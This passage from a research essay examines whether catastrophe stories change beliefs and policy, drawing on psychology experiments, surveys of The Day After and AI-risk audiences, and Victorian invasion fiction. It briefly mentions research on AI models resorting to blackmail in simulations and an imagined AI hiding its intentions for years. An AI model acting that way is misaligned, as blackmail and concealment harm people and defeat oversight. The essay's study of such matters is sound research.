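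The claim would be stronger if a government had cited the danger of AI to take a power, avoided the usual votes or courts, and kept the power after the fear had passed. Even then, the power might have been justified. *Symposium introduction* describes the political scientist Rita Floyd's theory of when securitisation is morally permissible, and a real threat of extinction would be a strong candidate for permissible securitisation. Nobody can be sure in advance whether a fear will prove justified, which is a good argument for putting expiry dates in AI laws and letting legislators vote to renew them if they still think the danger is real.

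## How a story persuades

Both defenders and critics of catastrophe scenarios assume that stories change what people think. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on students and mostly with stories unrelated to security policy. They have found several ways a story can persuade, but most of the effects are small.

Suppose Helen, a dental nurse, watches a film in which hackers shut down the national electricity grid in January. Hospital generators run out of fuel and several thousand people die. An engineer says the damaged transformers will take two years to replace. The film-makers want a law requiring power companies to keep spare transformers, a subject Helen has never thought about.

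### Getting lost in the story

Viewers of a good film stop noticing the room around them. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) measured it by having readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale.

In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students then answered questions about the real world, including how often a fatal stabbing happens in the United States, choosing from options that ranged from every ten minutes to every month. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought such killings were more common than less absorbed students did. The difference was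 only about one point on an index made from two eight-option questions, but it was clearly more than chance when Green and Brock combined the three experiments.

Absorbed readers also found less to object to. In one experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, compared with between ten and eleven for the less absorbed half.

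Telling people that the story was fiction made almost no difference. Green and Brock told some readers that it was a newspaper report, others that it was a short story and, in one experiment, a third group that it was a doctor's dream. Readers were about equally absorbed whatever the label, and their beliefs afterwards were mostly similar. But in each of these experiments about a third of readers couldn't correctly say afterwards which label they had seen, so it may not have registered. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock made readers confirm the label before they began. Only 11 of 165 then got it wrong, and the label still had no effect. Saying that a scenario is only a story may therefore protect readers less than its author thinks.

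The fourth experiment also provides the best evidence that absorption causes a change in beliefs. In the other three, the people who became absorbed might have differed from the rest in some other way. In this one, Green and Brock made some readers less absorbed by telling them to look for words that a child of nine or ten wouldn't understand. Those readers' agreement with the story's values averaged 4.65 out of 7, against 4.86 for people who read normally and 4.50 for people who hadn't read the story at all. The story was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to eat each other, and the questions were about loyalty and friendship, which are very different subjects from electricity grids.

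Later research suggests that stories are modestly more persuasive than other messages. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-story message, such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who got the story would be the more persuaded about 54 times in 100. Absorption in the story accounted for only a small part of the difference. All but two of the experiments were about health. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) found that the same story treatment had different effects on different groups of people, and cautioned against general claims about how stories work.

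Helen may also not believe the film. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), a study of 152 students, found that people who thought a story was realistic tended to be more absorbed in it. If Helen's brother works for the grid and has told her how engineers restore power by hand, she will probably spend the second half of the film thinking of objections to it.

### Ease of imagining

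By the end, Helen can easily picture a winter without electricity. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common events are generally easier to recall. But other things, such as a well-made film, can also make an event easy to recall.

Imagining an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Earlier experiments had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, which meant supplying causes for it. Carroll wanted to know whether making an event easier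 to imagine could produce the same effect.

The two groups had the same information about the election, but their predictions differed because Carroll had asked them to picture different outcomes, so at least one group was wrong about Carter's chances. This problem is separate from the conjunction fallacy because it can affect a forecast of one simple event with no chain of details.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or getting arrested came to think the event more likely to happen to them. They also found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

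These are all familiar events, and a catastrophe may be much harder to picture. People seem to take difficulty as evidence too. In one psychology study, people asked to recall twelve times they had been assertive, which is hard, rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall twelve times they hadn't been. So if Helen tries and fails to imagine something very strange, such as an AI that hides its intentions for years, she may end up thinking it less likely than before.

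### What remains after two weeks

Within two weeks Helen has forgotten most of the plot. But Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that part of a story's influence can grow over time.

In one experiment, 58 people read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters made 16 remarks about the real world. Half of the remarks were false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Some participants answered questions straight away and the others about two weeks later. Among those who answered straight away, readers of the kidnapping story were 0.34 points closer to the false claims on a nine-point scale than readers of the unrelated story. Among those who answered later, the difference was 0.61 points.

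Appel and Richter's explanation is that readers forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim. On Sunday night Helen remembers that an actor said transformers take two years to replace, and she gives the claim little weight. Later she remembers the two years but not the actor. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter didn't test whether forgetting the source caused the increase, and the increase itself is also uncertain. Their statistical test showed that the gap between the effects of true and false remarks had widened. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the 0.27-point increase for false remarks alone.

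The immediate effect has more support, though the findings are somewhat inconsistent. In a 1997 experiment, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis found that students accepted unsupported claims from a story only if it was set at a university other than their own. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional Narratives Change Beliefs*, repeated the experiment three times and reported "mixed corroboration". They found that stories could change beliefs, but not that the setting mattered.

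Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called sleeper effects "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and ran 16 experiments to find out what conditions they need. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in a meta-analysis titled *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason to doubt them had made a strong impression at first. It grew more if people learned the reason for doubt after the message. Helen knew the film was fiction before she watched it, which makes a sleeper effect less likely. *Slaughterbots* may be a better candidate, since anyone who takes the executive's pitch for a real one, as some of Russell's colleagues did, finds out afterwards that he is an actor.

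Oschatz and Marker found that the persuasive advantage of stories over other messages didn't grow with time. It was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at later tests, on average two months afterwards, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't directly contradict Appel and Richter, who compared a story with no message on the subject. It is also compatible with ordinary forgetting, because if the effects of stories and brochures fade at the same rate, the difference between them could stay constant for a while even as people forget nearly everything.

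### Fiction remembered like experience

Some years later, Helen is on a hospital board, and a colleague asks what would happen if the power failed for a week. She thinks of a dark corridor and a nurse pumping air into a patient by hand, which she has seen only in the film.

Daniel and Musgrave call memories like this synthetic experiences, meaning impressions of the world that people take from stories and then use much as they would use their own experiences. The idea is most plausible for events that hardly anyone has lived through, because a general who has never fought a nuclear war has no memory of one to compare with the film he saw.

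Green and Brock offer some evidence for this. When their readers misremembered the label on "Murder at the Mall", the most common mistake was to say that a story labelled as fiction had really happened. Green and Brock suggested that a vivid story leaves concrete images, much as real events do, and that readers took those images as a sign that it was true. The story was adapted from a true account, so these readers were right that the murder had happened. In the fourth experiment, where readers had to confirm the label first, most of the errors were to say that a story labelled as fact was fiction. A 2003 experiment by Marsh, Meade and Roediger, cited by Appel and Richter, offers better evidence. Shortly after reading a story, people could usually say which facts they had got from it, but they were worse at this a week later.

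Forgetting where a fact came from is a much smaller error than treating the events of a thriller as one's own professional experience. The laboratory evidence concerns students and isolated facts, while Daniel and Musgrave's argument is about presidents and generals, who also have briefings, advisers and real experience to draw on. Their account explains how a novel could affect a decision about missiles, but it does not establish whether any novel has done so.

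### Fear and a remedy

The film also frightened Helen, and its makers hoped that fear would lead her to support their law. Messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat are called fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of them, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a milder message or none. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would be more persuaded about 58 times in 100.

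Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that a remedy would work and that they can help bring it about. The effect was also larger when the message asked people to do something once instead of repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances where fear appeals backfired, which is some evidence against the worry that a frightening film might make people care less.

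Researchers disagree somewhat about whether fear has any effect without efficacy. In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are not many, and the two reviews may be compatible, since a frightened person can easily change her attitude and then do nothing.

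Most fear appeals in this research concern personal risks such as smoking, which the frightened person can act to reduce. Helen can't buy spare transformers for the national grid. She may feel helpless because she thinks nobody in government would listen to a dental nurse. Or she may be willing to write to her MP but not know what to ask for, because the film ended with the lights going out and never mentioned spare transformers. An appeal at the end, like Russell's in *Slaughterbots*, deals with the second problem and perhaps a little of the first. *AI 2027* came out before its authors had written their recommendations, so readers it frightened had to look elsewhere for something to support.

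*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found across three experiments that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It found no evidence that the fiction reduced political trust or people's sense that they could affect politics, so a bleak story doesn't necessarily make people feel helpless. But a dystopia usually has a regime to overthrow, and a film about a power cut may not give viewers anyone to be angry with. Viewers who do get angry may blame someone the film-makers never had in mind, such as the power company's engineers.

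### Why concern can rise while judgement doesn't improve

Suppose Helen would have put the chance of such a blackout in the next ten years at 1 per cent before the film, and puts it at 3 per cent afterwards. Her new estimate is more accurate if the true figure is 5 per cent, but less accurate if it is half a per cent. The film would have changed her estimate by the same amount in either case, because its script, acting and special effects didn't depend on the true figure.

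Helen's greater concern could still be reasonable. A person can worry more about something without thinking it more likely, because she has just noticed it or understood how bad it would be. If transformers really do take two years to replace, she has learned something useful from the film about how long a blackout might last, but nothing about how likely one is. Oschatz and Marker's results fit this distinction fairly well, since stories did better than other messages at changing attitudes and intentions but had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs.

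To improve her estimate, Helen would need to know how often hackers have attacked power grids, how often they succeeded, and how long the outages lasted. Being worried might well lead her to look this up, but it might also make the frightening answers easier to remember.

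## What audiences believed after seeing catastrophe scenarios

Researchers have been surveying audiences of catastrophe scenarios since at least 1983. Their studies cover salience (how much people think about a disaster), beliefs (such as how likely they think it is), policy preferences (what they want governments to do) and behaviour. These don't always change together. A person might think about nuclear war every day for a week after seeing a film and still want their government to keep the same number of missiles.

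### *The Day After* and the people who missed it

*The Day After* is one of the few catastrophe scenarios to have reached enough people to affect a whole country's opinions. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the film's American audience at over 80 million, and a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell puts it at 100 million. Warnings about the film gave it extra publicity. According to Powell, schools handed out pamphlets telling children not to watch it alone, if at all, and the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents.

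*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households taken two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Opinion polls, which mostly covered government policy, had suggested that the film changed little. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about other things and found substantial changes, including in the salience of nuclear war and how likely people thought it was. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

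Research on fear appeals suggests that frightened people act when they believe they can make a difference, but these people planned to do more even though they expected their actions to achieve less. Perhaps they found it easy to tell an interviewer that they would do something.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy around it had contributed to its impact.

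*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) reports that viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons after seeing the film, while students who hadn't seen it became somewhat more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert and his colleagues tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to 316 non-viewers. They had expected the film to weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it frightened people without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The non-viewers' attitudes may have shifted because all the discussion made them think about nuclear war without showing them what it would look like. Steyaert acknowledged that most other studies of the film had not found this.

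The non-viewers' reactions make the film's effect hard to measure. Suppose concern about nuclear war rises by ten points among viewers and seven among non-viewers. Subtracting gives three points for watching the film. The other seven might be due to the publicity, which wouldn't have existed without the film, or to unrelated events. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have worried viewers and non-viewers alike.

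Crossen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by running random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to intervene. But the surveys would miss any effect of the next day's newspaper coverage or of arguments about the film at work.

The viewers also chose to watch. People who already feared nuclear war may have been more likely to see the film, or may have avoided it. A survey before the broadcast shows how worried viewers and non-viewers were at the start, but not how the non-viewers would have reacted to the film. To find that out, researchers have to assign some people to watch it and others not to.

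### Making a risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported two experiments with a system that helps people write a disaster story about themselves. Participants answered questions about their lives, and the system used the answers to write an opening. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested the next few words. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to medical training grants that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the second, with 894 people, it was about hackers attacking satellites, which caused everyday services that depend on them to fail.

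Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or a world where sounds turn into colours. Everyone then rated how clearly they could imagine the problem affecting them and how relevant it felt to their lives, which the researchers call psychological closeness.

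People who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than those who read an expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Compared with those who wrote about something irrelevant, they felt closer by 0.80 and 0.90. The expert's story about satellites, which came from a NATO workshop, was a typical catastrophe scenario that described how an attack would disrupt daily life. Subtracting the first pair of differences from the second suggests that its readers felt roughly half a standard deviation closer to the risk than those who wrote about something irrelevant.

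One participant wrote that the story "made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life". Others had not known that card payments rely on satellites. Defenders of scenarios would count this as a success, because people noticed a weakness in something they used every day.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories could make people care more about those who will live with climate change. The participants, all American parents, read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. A control group read a formal policy document. A second group read the same content in AI-written letters from an imaginary person living in 2050. A third group read AI-written letters that were written as if by their own grown-up child and used the child's real name, age and location.

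The stranger's letters increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points, and their own child's letters increased it by 0.54. The lack of a clear difference is surprising, since most parents presumably care more about their own children than about strangers.

Closeness and empathy are related to salience but different from it, and these participants had just spent several minutes on the subject. Researchers could measure salience by asking them a month later which problems the country faces, without naming any.

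### Beliefs about the danger

Several recent studies asked people about the risks of AI after they had read or heard a warning, though none of the warnings was a novel or a film. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. The study also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change anyone's opinion in a single session. The packet contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

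The 97 people in this group came to see AI's effect on society less positively. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Opinions therefore almost certainly changed, though the Bayes factor doesn't measure by how much. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but that result is weaker because the questions before and after were different.

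The result on losing control of AI is also hard to interpret, because the second survey used more extreme statements about this danger than the first, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. The Doomsday readers' average agreement fell by 0.14, from 3.21 to 3.07. It fell by more in the two groups that read neutral articles about chatbots (0.29 and 0.41) and the two that read about recommendation systems (about 0.7). Compared with those groups, the Doomsday readers probably became more worried. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, and found it inconclusive.

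So news and argument can change beliefs about AI, at least for an hour. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a similar effect. A story might change beliefs more or less than a white paper would, but neither study compared the two.

A public talk and discussion changed some audience members' estimates of the risk from AI. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes discussing arguments and counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched surveys from 89 audience members. Before and after the event, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

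The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because people chose from broad bands and the median moved up by one band. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

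Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI, mostly academic researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and randomly assigned each one of four readings. One came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Field chose it because it describes a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future, though it is an argument rather than fiction. The others were a piece by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction.

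Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but Field couldn't rule out chance as the cause. The four readings had similar effects, though participants found Russell's piece the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading offered "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

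This is weak evidence that *Situational Awareness* doesn't persuade experts, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is six times the advantage that Oschatz and Marker found for stories over other messages. Even if *Situational Awareness* were considerably more persuasive than the *Wired* article, the survey would probably have missed the difference.

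The climate letters offer a better test of whether stories make disasters seem more likely. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine something, the letters might be expected to make both futures seem more likely. They barely changed how likely people thought the bad future was, and they made the good one seem *less* likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. They also found no clear sign that the letters made the future seem more vivid than the report did, so the letters may not have been vivid enough to test the idea. Still, the result suggests that adding a hopeful ending to a catastrophe scenario may make a good outcome seem less credible.

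### What people wanted done, and what they did

In the As-If Machine experiments, the effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on policy preferences differed. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the people who wrote a story about themselves supported science funding or satellite security.

| Subject | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
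|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Readers of the expert-written NATO scenario supported satellite security about 0.13 standard deviations more than people who had written about an irrelevant topic. This estimate comes from subtraction, and its margin of error is about as large as the estimate itself. The scenario made the risk feel much closer but barely changed what people wanted done about it.

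Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which news outlets had covered about 30 times as much as satellite security in the previous two years. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing a personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had almost no effect on the rest. At Harvard, too, the newcomers' estimates moved the most. A scenario may therefore change more minds when few people have heard of the danger. If so, an AI disaster story probably had a better chance of changing opinions in 2022 than after the warnings of September 2026.

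Some participants also found details of the story unbelievable, such as a 14-month wait. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid less attention to policy. A story about missing a hospital appointment may make someone worry about hospitals without thinking about training grants, much as Helen worried about blackouts without thinking about transformers.

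Powdthavee and colleagues found no evidence that the climate letters changed policy preferences. On a seven-point scale of support for a package of climate policies, readers of the stranger's letters scored 0.01 points lower than readers of the report, and readers of the child's letters scored 0.05 lower. The margin of error was about 0.2 points either way, so a large effect is very unlikely.

This is puzzling, because people with more empathy for the future tended to support the policies more. Each extra point of empathy was associated with about half a point more support. If empathy caused the support, the stranger's letters should have raised it by about a third of a point. Perhaps empathy doesn't cause support, and the same kind of people tend to have both. Or the letters may have had another effect that cancelled the increase, such as making the good future seem out of reach. The experiment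 can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't control how much empathy each person felt.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science site. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, varying whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots" and whether people gave their opinion before or after saying which science fiction films and programmes they had seen. Neither change made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first.

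The campaigners' slogan doesn't seem to be the reason the public dislikes these weapons, which helps them answer critics who accused them of "Hollywood paranoia". Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. But Young and Carpenter tested the effect of a phrase and a list of titles, not of watching a film. Nearly everyone already knew about the Terminator, so a reminder may have had little effect. And devoted fans might oppose the weapons for some other reason, such as a greater interest in technology.

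The dystopian fiction that Jones and Paris tested changed people's opinions about which political methods are acceptable. It did not appear to make people feel less able to affect politics, whereas people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after watching *The Day After*. The difference may come partly from the questions, since Schofield and Pavelchak asked the film's viewers about nuclear war in particular, which most people would find harder to influence than politics in general.

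Few of these studies measured behaviour. Powdthavee and colleagues gave each participant a 50-cent bonus and invited them to donate it to a reforestation charity. Compared with the report, the stranger's letters raised the share who donated by three percentage points and the child's by four, but both results could easily be due to chance. The As-If Machine experiment on satellites asked only about intentions, such as whether people would vote against a politician who wanted to cut funding for satellite security. These intentions rose by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. But most voters will never face such a choice, and those who do will have other reasons to vote for or against the politician.

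### Who took part, and when researchers asked them

The studies also differ in what people saw and in who decided that they should see it.

| Study | What people saw | Kind | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schofield and Pavelchak | *The Day After* | Fiction | Viewers |
| Jones and Paris | Dystopian narratives | Fiction | Researchers |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | A story about the participant's own life | Fiction | Researchers |
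| Powdthavee and colleagues | Letters from 2050 | Fiction based on climate projections | Researchers |
| Young and Carpenter | "Killer robots" and questions about films | Wording and question order | Researchers |
| Hou and colleagues | The "Doomsday" packet | Argument, news and company research | Researchers |
| Field | *Situational Awareness* and three other texts | Argument and news | Researchers |
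| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Argument | Audience members |

Self-selection affected the Harvard survey most. About 180 people chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate was already 50 per cent when they arrived, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who came with an open mind and left unimpressed may also have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Those who did had just listened to a speaker whose opinion was obvious and who later co-wrote the paper. The results may still be accurate, but they describe an audience that was already sympathetic. The first readers of *AI 2027*, most of whom already followed AI, were probably sympathetic too.

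Random assignment solves this problem only if people stay in the study. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed, as planned, only the 1,654 of 2,422 eligible participants who opened both accounts of the future. That left 659 people in the report group, 515 with the stranger's letters and 480 with the child's. If the groups started at about the same size, roughly 82 per cent of the report group remained, but only 64 and 60 per cent of the two letter groups. The parents who opened both letters may have been unusually patient or interested in the climate. Such people would probably support climate policies more, which would make the letters seem more persuasive than they were, yet the letters still showed no effect on policy support.

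Paying people to take part creates a different problem, because they read stories they would never have chosen. Someone who dislikes science fiction would avoid it outside the laboratory, so an experiment that includes them may exaggerate a story's effect on the public. It may also understate the effect on fans, who would rewatch a film and talk about it for weeks.

Nearly all the recent studies measured opinions straight after the reading, the writing or the talk, and none measured them again months later to see whether the change had lasted. Policy usually changes slowly, so a belief that lasts only an afternoon is unlikely to affect it. Researchers who studied *The Day After* timed their measurements better, but they couldn't separate the film's effect from that of its publicity.

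### An experiment on the story form

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling a warning as a story. The climate letters study comes closest, because it compared the letters with a report on the same two futures. But the letters were also more conversational and personal than the report, and some readers may have disliked that an AI wrote them. The As-If Machine experiments only compared one kind of story with another.

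A better experiment would start with one list of events, such as the steps by which hackers cause a long blackout. Writers would turn the list into a story with characters, a dated timeline without characters, and an ordinary report. All three would have the same length, facts, probability estimate and proposed law. Each version would go to a different group of readers, and a fourth group would read about something else. The researchers would need several writers for each version, so that they don't mistake one writer's skill for an effect of the format.

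Researchers would randomly assign people to the four groups and analyse everyone, including those who stopped early. They could measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problems before mentioning blackouts. They would measure belief by asking for the probability of a blackout of a stated length by a stated date. They could measure policy preference by having people divide a fixed budget among several dangers, and behaviour by offering a real chance to write to a politician and counting the letters. They would then ask again after two weeks and after six months.

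Such an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, the size Oschatz and Marker found. If half of the participants dropped out within six months, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,400 people in total.

Researchers should also test a story about a danger whose frequency they know, such as serious floods in a particular region. They could then check whether the story moved people's estimates towards the true figure or away from it. This would test the critics' claim that scenarios mislead people about likelihood. A survey about human extinction can't test that claim, because nobody knows how likely extinction is.

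Even this experiment would not measure the effect of public controversy, which seems to have added to the film's impact in 1983. To measure that, a campaign could release a new film in some randomly chosen cities a few months before the others, and survey residents of all the cities, whether or not they had seen it. The difference between the two groups of cities would include the effect of local publicity. But if the film caused a national controversy, people in every city would hear about it, and comparing cities would no longer isolate the film's effect.

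## Invasion novels, nuclear war films and defence policy

Surveys and experiments can show how a story affected its audience, but not whether it changed what a government did. To find that out, we need to apply the test of influence set out at the start to letters, diaries, minutes and dates. People most often cite *The Battle of Dorking* and *The Day After*, but the strongest evidence of influence concerns the novelist William Le Queux.

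### George Chesney's invasion of England

On 8 February 1871, shortly after Prussia and its allies had defeated France, George Chesney wrote to the Edinburgh publisher John Blackwood. He suggested that a story about a successful invasion of England might bring home to the country "the necessity for a thorough reorganisation" (quoted in Clarke, 1997, *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*).

Chesney was a military engineer who had been severely wounded at Delhi in 1857 and had just come home to found a college for engineers bound for India. He had never published fiction. People who worried about invasion normally wrote tracts, one of which, from 1850, ran to 410 pages. Chesney instead copied Erckmann-Chatrian, a pair of French novelists who had described Napoleon's wars from a conscript's point of view. His narrator is an old man telling his grandchildren how he fought as a half-trained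 volunteer fifty years before.

In the story, part of the British fleet has been lured away and torpedoes disable much of the rest. A German-speaking army lands in Sussex and breaks through the British line on the hills near Dorking, a market town south of London. Woolwich, the country's only arsenal, falls. The victors break up the empire and tax what remains. The narrator says a little firmness and foresight might have prevented it all.

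*Blackwood's Magazine* published *The Battle of Dorking* in May 1871. *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* (Kirkwood, 2012) reports that the story sold more than 80,000 copies as a sixpenny booklet in June and another 30,000 in July. *Scrutinizing The Battle of Dorking* (Matin, 2011) calls it the first major example in a long line of British invasion scares in print.

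William Gladstone, the prime minister, was trying to hold down military spending and attacked the story in a speech to a working men's Liberal association at Whitby. He said he wouldn't mind it if the British could keep it to themselves, but foreigners would hear of it and laugh. He allowed that people who wrote such things might be sincere, but said the practical result was "the spending of more and more of your money", and warned, "Be on your guard against alarmism." He objected to the cost and the embarrassment but, at least in that passage, gave no reason to think that the army could have stopped an invasion.

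Kirkwood says that the idea for the army's manoeuvres of September 1871 came from Chesney's story, published four months earlier. On 16 September the Duke of Cambridge, who commanded the army, watched from the hills west of Dorking as more than 18,000 men attacked just under 10,000 defenders.

The place and timing of the manoeuvres suggest that Chesney's story may have influenced them, but there are other obvious explanations. Prussia's victories had given every army in Europe a reason to practise, and the attackers at these manoeuvres used Prussian tactics. Clarke notes that the whole country was already discussing army reform when Chesney proposed his tale. The evidence lacks an order or letter in which a minister or general gives the story as the reason for the manoeuvres. It also lacks one for the thirteen forts that the government had completed around London by 1903, three of which overlooked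 Chesney's battlefield. Kirkwood himself accepts that nobody can directly link the story to the forts.

The story's effect on political argument is much better documented. Philip Muntz, a Liberal MP, told the Commons in 1872 that such publications had stimulated a panic, though he thought the worry about the army was "not, perhaps, altogether unfounded". Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and Conservative MP, cited the story in 1877 when he warned about torpedoes, but said he was no alarmist.

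It also led to a useful argument about how many ships an invasion would need. William Harcourt, another Liberal MP, wrote to *The Times* that invasion was impossible and that he was more afraid of being run over by a hansom cab than of being slaughtered by a German. In May 1872 he lectured to an audience of officers and gave a figure for the transports the British and French had needed to carry their armies to the Crimea in 1854. An engineer captain wrote in to say that the true number was less than a quarter of Harcourt's, which meant that invasion would be easier than Harcourt had claimed. Chesney's brother Charles, a well-known military historian, found further errors, and Harcourt eventually admitted his ignorance. Like Scharre and Russell in the dispute over *Slaughterbots*, they were arguing about a story whose assumptions they could check.

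Writing fiction may have protected Chesney as well. Charles Macgregor, who ran military intelligence for India, lost his post after publishing a factual book in 1884 about India's poor defences. Chesney had annoyed much of the government front bench but continued to be promoted. Kirkwood attributes the difference partly to Macgregor's more exposed position and partly to Chesney's choice of fiction, which let him deny that he was trying to sway ministers.

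The German invasion imagined in *The Battle of Dorking* never happened. A London publisher reissued the story in September 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, with a preface observing that warnings to one generation must have been very ineffective if they apply equally well to the next.

### William Le Queux and the German spies

William Le Queux, an Anglo-French journalist, wrote invasion stories for a living. The invaders in *The Great War in England in 1897*, published in 1894, were French and Russian, but by 1906 they were German. Other authors also changed enemies. *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914* (Melby, 2019) lists stories from 1896 alone in which Britain fights the United States, fights the United States and France together, and joins the United States against France and Germany. Real alliances don't change that quickly, so the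 choice of enemy in any one story was poor evidence of where the danger lay.

The *Daily Mail* ran Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* from March to July 1906 and advertised it by sending men dressed as Prussian soldiers through the streets of London. According to a popular anecdote, the paper's owner redirected the novel's German advance through towns where he hoped to gain readers, but Melby traces this story to a memoir whose author doesn't say how he knew. The often repeated claim that the book sold a million copies comes from Le Queux. Melby argues that many readers enjoyed invasion stories as a spectacle they could join in, because the fighting came through places they knew. If so, high sales aren't evidence that the public was frightened.

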